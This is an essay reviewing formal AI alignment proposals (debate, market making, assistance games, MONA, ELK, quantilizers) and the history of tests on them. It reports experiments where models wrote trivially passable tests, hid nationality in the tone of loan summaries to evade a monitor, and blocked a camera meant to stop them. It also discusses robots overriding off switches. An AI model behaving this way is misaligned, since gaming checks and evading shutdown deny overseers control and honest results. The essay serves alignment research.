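The estimate starts at 500. If the adversary reveals ten coins at random and seven are heads, the estimate ends at 7 + 495 = 502. A predictor trained to forecast the person's answer should therefore output about 502, even though it has access to the right answer, 700. The adversary earns 0.5 for every coin it reveals. Hubinger's amendment would help if the person knew to ask for the predictor's forecasts about smaller groups of coins, but Shah thought it unreasonable to assume that people would find the right strategy for every question.

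Shah suspected that training might fail even if the person had time to see every coin. Once the predictor reports the true total from the start, nothing the adversary shows will change the prediction, so the adversary gets no reward. An adversary that sometimes reveals a coin and sometimes stays silent keeps the person's final answer uncertain, and so continues to get reward. Hubinger objected that such an adversary isn't myopic, because it considers how its behaviour affects the predictor's training. Shah answered that this behaviour also gets more reward at each step, and asked how anyone would train an adversary to ignore that. Hubinger suggested combining ordinary step-by-step reinforcement learning with inspection of the models, but conceded that it was unclear whether this would work.

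Shah seems to have the stronger argument. Debate is zero-sum, which gives theorists standard tools for proving that self-play approaches an equilibrium. Market making isn't zero-sum, because the predictor's loss depends on the person's final answer and the adversary's reward depends on the predictor's next forecast. Hubinger describes what the forecast would mean if it settled, but doesn't prove that training makes it settle.

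A settled belief can also be false. One commenter imagined an adversary whose first message persuades the person to give a wrong answer and read nothing further, which would make the forecast perfectly stable. The commenter noted that debate has the same problem, and Hubinger agreed that some false arguments might convince people even after they had heard every reply.

Someone else asked what the predictor would do with a question that takes far longer to settle than any it had trained on, such as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" asked in 1690. Hubinger said the answer depended on unknown facts about how neural networks generalise, and guessed that just scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model. Hubinger presented market making as a good target for training, and how to reach it as an unsolved problem.

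### A notebook and a prompted test

The first implementation came four years later, when Holmes (2024) built a toy version for a course on AI alignment. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* showed that openly available language models could play the two roles. Holmes had not yet implemented the training step and said that the work fell short of evaluating the proposal.

In *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. They prompted one copy of a model to answer a yes-or-no question with a claim, a reason and a number between 0 and 1. They told a second copy to write one sentence that would move that number as far as possible, "without making up information". The first copy then answered again, with access to all the arguments so far. The process stopped after ten answers, or earlier if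 the last three numbers were within 0.2 of each other.

The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas from online forums (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuition and fairness (two parts of the ETHICS dataset). The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each model's first answer to its last.

| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
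|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −0.31 |
| Qwen (7 models) | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

The paper reports an average of −1.00 for the five GPT models on justice, but the rows in its table average −0.31. Leaving out GPT-4.1-nano, the only one of the five that improved, gives −1.00.

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. The two open GPT models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each got worse on four of the five datasets. Llama's 5-point gain on TruthfulQA came almost entirely from its 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained an average of 1 point. Qwen's gains were much more consistent. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved by between 11 and 18 points on every dataset, and only the smallest Qwen model lost accuracy on any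 of them.

Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers. The Qwen results roughly fit this explanation, although the largest Qwen model gained more on average than the next largest. The other families don't fit it. The smallest GPT-4.1 model gained most among the GPTs, and the largest Llama gained most among the Llamas.

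### Which parts of the proposal Gho and colleagues tested

In the experiment, many models answered more accurately after a second copy had argued with them. The only baseline is the model's first answer, so we can't tell whether the market mechanism was responsible. A model might have improved as much by reconsidering its answer several times. Gho and colleagues could have checked this by asking for the same number of answers without any arguments, or with arguments written for no particular purpose.

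The experiments also didn't train any model. The adversary's reward was only described in an instruction, and the predictor never learned from being swayed by a bad argument, though that learning is supposed to make the method work. One of the paper's sample questions asks whether it is wrong to wash dishes with dishwashing liquid. The model answers 0.0, meaning certainly acceptable, so an adversary can move the number only by arguing for the wrong answer. In Hubinger's version, a later argument should correct the prediction, and training should make the predictor harder to fool next time. A model that is only prompted has to resist bad arguments without that training, which may be one reason accuracy sometimes fell.

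No person took part either. Hubinger's predictor forecasts what someone will believe, whereas these models stated their own views. The study therefore doesn't show whether a forecast of human belief settles, or whether it is correct when it does. The stopping rule is also a weak substitute for an equilibrium, because answers of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45 would satisfy it even though the model had changed sides twice.

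The same model played both roles in every run, and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both copies would act in good faith. They say market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but the paper contains no debate results and doesn't describe how they ran the debates, so the comparison is weak evidence. They also credit the 2020 proposal to Holmes, although the link in their reference leads to Hubinger's post.

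Nobody appears to have trained a model with market making and published the results. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page lists three posts, none of which reports an experiment.

Hubinger made a testable prediction that, after training, the predictor should be better than the original language model at forecasting what people think once they have read the relevant arguments. The short stories from the debate studies would suit this test well. Researchers could collect readers' final probabilities, train a predictor on them, and measure how well it forecasts new readers' probabilities and how often its settled answers are right.

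The coin example would take even fewer resources to test, since a simple program could stand in for the person. In 2020, Shah talked about coding it. The most informative version would give the person time to see every coin, because Hubinger's argument implies that the predictor should then settle on the true total, while Shah doubted that it would.

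## What happened to other formal proposals?

Debate, iterated amplification, market making and prover–verifier games may be well known partly because people tried to test them, so looking only at those four could be misleading about how formal proposals fare. Assistance games, approval-directed agents, eliciting latent knowledge and quantilizers date from roughly the same period but have received less attention.

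### A machine that doesn't know the goal

In an assistance game, a machine tries to serve a person's goal without knowing what that goal is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a set of numbers, θ, that only the human knows. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

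"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that the best strategies in its game between a person and a robot depend only on the current situation and the robot's beliefs about θ, the person's preferences. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. The paper also proves that watching an expert is generally not the best way to learn what the expert wants. In its example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, and the robot would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but a robot that infers they value the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

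The same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot with a plan can carry it out immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always blocks harmful plans and allows good ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the robot does best to leave its off switch working. The paper proves that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or harmful.

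The incentive weakens when people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot prefers to act alone once e exceeds 40%. A robot that is 95% sure its plan is good prefers to act alone once e exceeds 5%. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would use the same reasoning to override an adult. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

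### Building houses in Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games used very small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to solve them with exponentially less computation, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had still considered fewer than 20 possible goals. Its own test had more than 10<sup>400</sup>. In it, a person builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct move by either player earns both of them a point, and each wrong move loses both a point.

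Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. Early in training, the assistant guessed mostly wrong, so it learned that placing blocks loses points and built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated guessing from acting. Their network predicts the blueprint and the person's next moves, and a search like AlphaZero's uses those predictions to plan. The assistant practised with a simulated person that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions.

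They compared it with two assistants that imitated people. One learned to predict a builder's next moves, much as a language model learns to predict text. The other had further training on recordings of an expert helper. The table shows results with the simulated person.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
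| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with the different assistants. They rated the one from the assistance game 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the one that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistance-game assistant also learned from corrections: when a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

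This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a scale many researchers had thought impractical, but weaker evidence that they produce better assistants than current methods do. The imitating assistant had only nine sessions with an expert to learn from, and the paper did not compare assistance games with RLHF, the method they are supposed to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would require people to judge single moves, such as whether a step to the left was more useful than a step up, which is hard to do.

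The experiment also didn't test the claims about safety. There was no off switch, and the simulated person didn't change its behaviour to teach the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on what the person wants rather than what they approve of. The training program can calculate that reward in Minecraft because it has the blueprint, but most of what people ask of an assistant has no blueprint.

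They suggest how language models could be trained this way. One model would play a user with a written task, and a second model, which could also read the task, would score the result. The assistant would gain little by fooling the user, but it could still learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when Kenton and colleagues trained her without a critic.

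A follow-up, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), applies the theory to language models without training them. The assistant lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answers to a possible question, and estimates how much those answers would improve the result. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. This is close to the calculation that makes the robot in the off-switch game wait.

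The researchers tried it on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, the assistant asked for less clarification overall when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and generally asked for less clarification the harder they reasoned. Language models simulated all the users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list tests with real people as an important next step.

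### Approval instead of results

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Christiano expected this to fail more gracefully than giving an agent a goal. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a careless agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. The drawback is that the agent's decisions are limited by the overseer's ability to recognise good ones. When it plays chess, for example, it makes the moves its overseer considers good, even if it could find better ones.

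The 2014 proposal was an informal argument. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), and tested it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows it, whereas MONA gives credit only for the immediate reward, which can include an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

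MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one to score well. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The proof follows almost directly from the definition. It covers only which behavior training rewards, so a model could still plan ahead for other reasons, such as habits it learned earlier.

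In their first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass its own tests. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough. Some invented numbers show the difference between the two methods:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit for the tests in ordinary training | Credit for the tests under MONA |
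|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Correct but too easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the code look better. MONA favours neither easy nor hard tests, so it doesn't push the model towards easy ones. The results matched the theory. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. This held across ten training runs of each method. The researchers had to tell Gemini it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave much room for improvement.

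In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten version, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

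The monitor did not cause the hidden messages. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it in the tone. They suspect that earlier safety training had made it less likely to mention nationality openly.

Whether MONA works depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and checking the resulting decision. The hidden messages came back, because the summariser learned what tone would influence the frozen model. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems sensible without seeing how it turns out. This feature of MONA most resembles Christiano's proposal. Giving up feedback from results would be a serious drawback in areas where results are easy to measure.

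MONA would also rule out some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert players at the time but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and present it as preparation for more capable ones.

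They also used a small grid game in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. In the published data from one version, the agent did this in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA. That version used perfect approval, calculated from a policy that behaved as intended.

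*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with a model that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges that the agent may not have trained long enough to learn either the task or how to block the camera, so whether learned approval is safe remains an open question.

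### Reading answers from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in a 2021 report. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have information that the diamond is gone, but the people watching would think it was safe.

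A system trained to answer questions, using cases where people know the truth, can get those cases right either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two strategies give the same answers wherever people are right, so the training data can't distinguish them. The report presented this as an open problem and didn't offer a method with a proof. It sought a solution that would work even in the worst case, and rejected any idea for which it could describe a plausible failure.

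*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to avoid human answers altogether. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. If those probabilities are p and p′, the probe's penalty is

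(p − (1 − p′))<sup>2</sup> + min(p, p′)<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The total penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Training the probe doesn't require labels showing which answers are right.

To test whether this worked when a model's output was wrong, the researchers began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was a promising first result, though the model was copying the mistakes in its prompt, which is a mild form of untruthfulness.

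Features other than truth can also satisfy the formula. Suppose a probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for every question about animals, and does the reverse for every other question. Its penalty is zero, but it detects only whether a question is about animals. A probe that tracks what most people believe, the strategy the 2021 report warned about, could also score perfectly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) generalizes this objection, arguing that such probes find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it is knowledge. The earlier successes are compatible with this, because truth may well have been the most prominent feature in simple factual questions.

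Later tests used models deliberately trained to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They measured how well a model's output separated true statements from false ones with and without "Bob", and how much of the difference a probe could recover from the activations. The best probe recovered 89% of that difference, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on.

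That is encouraging, because an overseer would most need such a probe on questions too hard for people. But the best method was supervised, so it needs correct answers for training. The models also had a simple quirk tied to one word, which may have left their original knowledge unusually accessible. That knowledge might be harder to reach in a model that had learned to mislead people through long training. *MechELK* (2026) still uses quirky models as one of its main benchmarks. As with debate, researchers can only score a probe on questions whose answers they already know, which excludes the hard case in the 2021 report.

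### A good action instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 to limit reward hacking. They have the simplest guarantee of any proposal here. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

If q is 1%, the quantilizer can make any particular action at most 100 times as likely as it was before. Its expected cost is therefore at most 100 times the expected cost of an ordinary action, or in general

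expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected cost of an ordinary action.

This limit holds for any kind of harm, including harms the designer never thought of, as long as harm is never scored as negative. If one ordinary action in a million causes a disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's actions will. A system that always takes the top-scoring action has no such limit, because that action could be one that causes a disaster.

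The guarantee gets weaker over many steps. If a system makes ten decisions and picks from the best tenth of its options each time, a disastrous sequence could become up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but then needs a distribution of ordinary plans to draw from. The bound also gives little protection against harms that are already common.

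It isn't clear that anyone has tested a quantilizer on a language model. Farquhar and colleagues mention the idea only in passing, as another way to avoid optimising a reward too hard. But best-of-N sampling, which Arcadia Alignment used to study debate, is similar. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers makes any answer at most N times as likely, so the quantilizer's bound applies with N in place of 1 ÷ q.

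In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, choosing among more solutions without a critic made a model's programming answers less accurate. This doesn't contradict the bound. If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, choosing one of four with a scorer that always prefers wrong answers would raise the error rate to about 76%. The bound is 4 × 30%, or 120%, so it rules nothing out. The experiments show how little the bound helps against ordinary mistakes, but they don't measure its effect on the rare disasters it is meant to guard against.

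### Proposals still without a test

Several claims in this group, including the off-switch theorem, appear not to have been tested on a capable model. A suitable experiment would be to train a language model to remain uncertain about a person's goal, then see whether it lets that person shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model of many complicated situations. They wanted researchers to study and design agents with this kind of uncertainty, but they didn't provide a way to train one.

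Christiano's original proposal went further than MONA. It would also have applied approval to an agent's internal reasoning, so that the agent performed each calculation because the overseer would approve of it. Christiano described the implementation details as illustrative at best, so experimenters have no definite method to try. The worst-case version of ELK is untested because the goal in the 2021 report was a method that works in every case. An experiment can show that a method fails, but no number of successes would prove that it always works.

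The list also includes market making, which Hubinger wanted to see tested, and the versions of iterated amplification in which the overseer also inspects the model during training.

Quantilizers would be the easiest of these to test. Researchers could sample 1,000 answers from a model, have a flawed scorer rank them, and pick one at random from the top ten. By repeating this with larger and smaller fractions of the answers, they could measure how quickly rare harmful answers become more common and how much useful performance the model gains. Taylor's bound limits how much the harm could increase, but only an experiment can show how close a real scorer comes to that limit.

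## How long did it take to test each proposal, and why?

Quantilizers may have gone ten years without a test on a language model, while prover–estimator debate was tested on one within a year. The table below covers the five proposals with the best-documented tests. Each interval runs from the month a proposal appeared to the month someone published the first test of the relevant kind, so it includes the time spent writing up the results. For example, the Anthropic researcher who posted the 2023 update on debate training had written the core of that update several months earlier. The last two columns count only tests on language models. Earlier, obscure tests may exist.

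| Proposal | Published | First toy test | First test with people | First prompted test | First trained test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | May 2018 | May 2018 (none) | Late 2019 (about 1 year 6 months) | November 2023 (5 years 6 months) | Late 2023, answers assigned (about 5 years 6 months); August 2026, capable models choosing their own answers (8 years 3 months) |
| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | October 2018 (none) | By February 2019 (4 months at most) | 2021 (about 3 years) | September 2021, part of the loop (2 years 11 months) |
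| Market making | June 2020 | June 2024 (4 years) | No test yet | November 2025 (5 years 5 months) | No test yet |
| Prover–verifier games | August 2021 | August 2021 (none) | July 2024 (2 years 11 months) | 2026 (over 4 years) | July 2024 (2 years 11 months) |
| Prover–estimator debate | June 2025 | No test yet | No test yet | June 2026 (1 year) | June 2026 (1 year) |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Holmes used language models in the June 2024 market-making notebook, so it could count as a prompted test instead of a toy one. The prompted test of prover–estimator debate is the baseline that Guan and Hou ran on 300 questions without updating either model. Doubly-efficient debate, published in 2023, has no row because nobody seems to have tested it as designed.

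### Eight years, or no time at all

For debate, the wait ranged from nothing to more than eight years, depending on what counts as a test. The 2018 paper already included the game with handwritten digits. People were debating physics about 18 months later, but the first controlled comparison with human judges came in 2022. GPT-4 argued before human judges in November 2023, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* followed in September 2024. In that experiment and Anthropic's, researchers assigned the debaters their answers. Google DeepMind's experiment of August 2026 let a capable model choose its own answer, as the proposal intended. Another team had posted a smaller experiment of this kind shortly before.

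Under a looser definition that includes a 2019 experiment by Perez and colleagues, the wait to test debate was little more than a year. Guan and Hou list that experiment among the implementations of debate with language models, but its agents picked out sentences from a passage and did not write their own arguments.

A stricter definition would require human judges during training, which nobody appears to have done yet. This could matter a good deal, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people respond to debates differently from the models that stand in for them.

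How long iterated amplification took to test depends on which test is counted. It had a working toy version on the day it was announced and tests with people within months, so by those measures it was the quickest of the five proposals. But more than eight years later, nobody has published a test of the whole loop, in which people split the questions and a language model learns from the combined answers.

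Some older proposals took even longer to test. Assistance games date from 2016, and their first large test with people came in 2025. Approval-directed agents date from 2014, and MONA, which tests a related idea, also came out in 2025.

### What researchers expected

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) called for testing debate in natural language with real people as soon as possible, but didn't predict when language models would be ready. It suggested experiments that could start sooner, such as studying games without language and having people debate questions on which judges tend to be biased.

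*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) developed the second suggestion into a research programme. People would play both debaters and the judge, and researchers would apply the lessons once models could argue. Irving and Askell thought machine learning was still "too primitive to do many interesting tasks", but saw no reason for research on human judges to wait. They also announced that OpenAI was starting this work and hiring full-time social scientists.

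They had already tried some informal versions. In one, two people argue before a judge about whether a photograph that only they can see shows a cat or a dog. The two players can draw rectangles to show where an ear should be, and each can reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture.

But Irving and Askell weren't sure the result would carry over to AI. A judge could ruin the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, but this works because people find it hard to invent details that quickly, and a model might not. Irving and Askell decided against a full experiment until someone had designed it more carefully.

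A debate between experts went worse. They argued over whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal, and the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never realised what had gone wrong. In the next debate, the judge was allowed to ask questions throughout.

Experiments with people had their own difficulties. Irving and Askell listed nine things a good debate task should have, two of them optional, and acknowledged that some conflict. For example, the researchers must know the true answer, but the false one has to be plausible. The experts must know more than the judge and also be good at lying, a skill few fields teach.

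These difficulties and researchers' choices explain much of the delay before controlled human tests. For instance, the physics team at OpenAI spent its time fixing the debate rules instead of measuring whether debate beat a baseline. Weak models can't explain the delay, because the human tests didn't need models.

In 2019, Irving and Askell asked whether a team of judges would do better than one person. Researchers could have begun testing this that year, but the question is still largely open. More than seven years later, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates with several judges as underexplored.

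### Waiting for models that could argue

The simplest explanation for the delay in tests with language models is that the models weren't good enough. In 2020, GPT-3 could not read a whole story of the kind that later debate studies used. By 2023, GPT-4 could debate such a story, but the debates helped judges no more than a lone consultant did. OpenAI introduced GPT-4-Turbo that November, and by February 2024 Khan and colleagues had published their positive results with it. This short gap suggests that researchers had been waiting for a better model.

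Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Elasky and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to expect a strong critic to notice things that a weaker judge misses.

Training also requires a judge that can be consulted hundreds of times per update and gives reliable verdicts. A person is too slow, and a small model may be too easy to sway, as Llama 3.1 8B was by emphatic language. Models that can work through a mathematical argument and are inexpensive enough to run this often are fairly recent.

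But several tests didn't need a capable model. Researchers could have tried Rohin Shah's coin example for market making in 2020. The 2018 digit game compared debate only with pixels chosen at random, so there was obvious work left to do. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* later ran an improved version with consultancy as a baseline. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, and a program works out the best moves exactly, so the experiment doesn't depend on progress in language models.

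### Questions of the right difficulty

Testing also gets harder as models improve, because the test needs questions that the researchers can grade and that the model often gets wrong, and these become rarer.

The team that trained Qwen models to debate mathematics used only the two hardest of the five levels in its dataset. Even so, when the judge was a Qwen model, it could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. A critic could therefore add little, and the different training methods gave similar results. The team asked readers to suggest other datasets, saying that AI developers had already worked hard to improve their models on many of the easily marked ones.

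Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly less than 60% of the time, but still suspects they may have been too easy to show whether optimising the critic helps.

This problem probably delayed informative results more than it delayed first attempts, because researchers can run a debate about an easy question but learn little about debate from it.

### Two players and one budget

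A model that trains against an opponent has to keep adjusting as the opponent changes. Google DeepMind's researchers found that debate took more training steps to reach its best accuracy than training with a judge alone, and that it made the software more complicated. They used one set of weights for both players, so learning one role may have interfered with learning the other. Separate weights would have avoided this but doubled the memory needed.

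They also had to find rules that worked, such as the limit on the critic's words. An early version that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. The Qwen team expects many versions of debate to fail in similar ways, and each failure may take a full training run to discover.

Such a run can be cheap. In the Qwen experiment, each step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, or half a cent per debate, so 100 steps cost about $250. Comparing four set-ups with three 100-step runs each would cost about $3,000. A larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

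Arcadia Alignment intended its best-of-N trees as a cheap substitute for such runs. But a full tree for one question cost around $500, twice as much as the whole Qwen run, partly because the tree used a much stronger model. At that rate, trees for all 28 questions in the main experiment would cost $14,000.

These costs matter to small groups, and they help explain why the Qwen team published results from one random seed. Elasky and colleagues relied on a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and donated credits from the AI company Thinking Machines. But a large AI company could easily pay for any of these experiments, so cost is a poor explanation for the eight-year wait.

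### Few hands

The papers suggest that few people work on these proposals, though nobody seems to have counted them. One researcher wrote Anthropic's 2023 update. Two people at Harvard, Guan and Hou, tested prover–estimator debate, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has three authors. Holmes built the market-making notebook for an online course.

Several of the tests also involved the same people. Julian Michael worked on the 2023 human debates and the 2024 self-play experiment, and Elasky and colleagues thank him for advice. One researcher mentored both the Qwen team and Arcadia Alignment's project.

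So few people work on these proposals that progress depends on what a handful of them decide to do next. Arcadia Alignment says there is still little work on debate as a reward for training, although that was the purpose of the 2018 proposal. Gho and colleagues knew of little earlier work on market making besides Holmes's notebook.

### Are the waits getting shorter?

It isn't clear that newer proposals are being tested sooner. The first trained test with language models took about five and a half years for debate, just under three for prover–verifier games and one for prover–estimator debate. But iterated amplification, from 2018, had a partial test as quickly as prover–verifier games did. Market making has gone about six and a half years without such a test, and doubly-efficient debate has gone three. A proposal from 2025 also can't have had a long wait yet.

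Apart from the early work on amplification, every prompted or trained test in the table came between late 2023 and 2026, whether the proposal was one year old or eight. This suggests that the time from proposal to test has shortened mostly because models improved. Researchers who proposed a method in 2018 had to wait for models that could carry it out, but such models already existed by 2025.

The recent burst of tests is probably partly due to growth in the number of researchers. At least five groups published tests of some form of debate in 2026, although models had been good enough for useful experiments since 2024. It's hard to separate the effect of more researchers from that of better models, because capable open models let small groups run experiments that once required a large laboratory. Better results may also attract more researchers.

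Market making and prover–verifier games are the best comparison, because the same models were available for both. In June 2024, Holmes published a notebook for market making that had no training step. A month later, a team at OpenAI published a full training experiment on prover–verifier games. Market making has its own technical problems, including doubts about whether its training would converge, but the models of 2024 were good enough to try it, and it seems that no well-funded team chose to.

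## What does the record say about the payoff of theory-first research?

Funders and researchers have to decide how much to invest in alignment theory long before anyone can test the results, so they have to forecast whether it will pay off. A forecaster starts with a base rate, the share of similar past efforts that succeeded, and then adjusts it for anything unusual about the case. The base rate for formal alignment proposals is hard to estimate because there are few past efforts and people disagree about what success means.

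### Three kinds of payoff

A proposal could pay off in three ways. Models trained with the method could behave as the theory predicted. A developer could use the method to train or supervise a model it released. The theory could also help experimenters decide what to look for, even if its prediction failed and nobody adopted the method.

The record looks worst for adoption. In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded a non-profit to work on alignment theory, first called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and soon renamed Resolution. In its launch post, Resolution acknowledges that no existing alignment-theory non-profit has yet affected deep learning at the largest scale. Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder who co-wrote the original debate proposal, told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all plan to use some version of scalable oversight,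 along with character training and a lot of monitoring. In these versions, models help supervise other models, but without the rules that the theorems depend on.

Theory seems to have a better record as a guide to later work. In 2018, Irving and colleagues warned that debaters might forget how to expose lies, and in 2026 Google DeepMind's researchers tested for this. Anil and colleagues concluded that a verifier should commit to its strategy first, and OpenAI's theory of its language-model game assumed the same order.

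But experiments have guided theory too. Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments were "found first in empirics", when people debated physics, and that theorists described them mathematically afterwards. Nobody would have run those debates without the 2018 proposal, so theory also contributed to the discovery. Experimenters have also been slow to follow up. Irving later commented that experiments since then had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

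Guidance is hard to quantify because nobody keeps a list of the times a theory sent experimenters in the wrong direction. The other two kinds of payoff can at least be counted.

### A base rate from three tests

Three formal proposals have been tested by training language models to play their central games: debate, prover–verifier games and prover–estimator debate. If success means that training moved the models in the direction the theory predicted, debate succeeded, because training with a critic produced more accurate answers than training with a judge alone. Prover–verifier games also succeeded, because the verifier became harder to fool. Prover–estimator debate failed, because neither player learned much.

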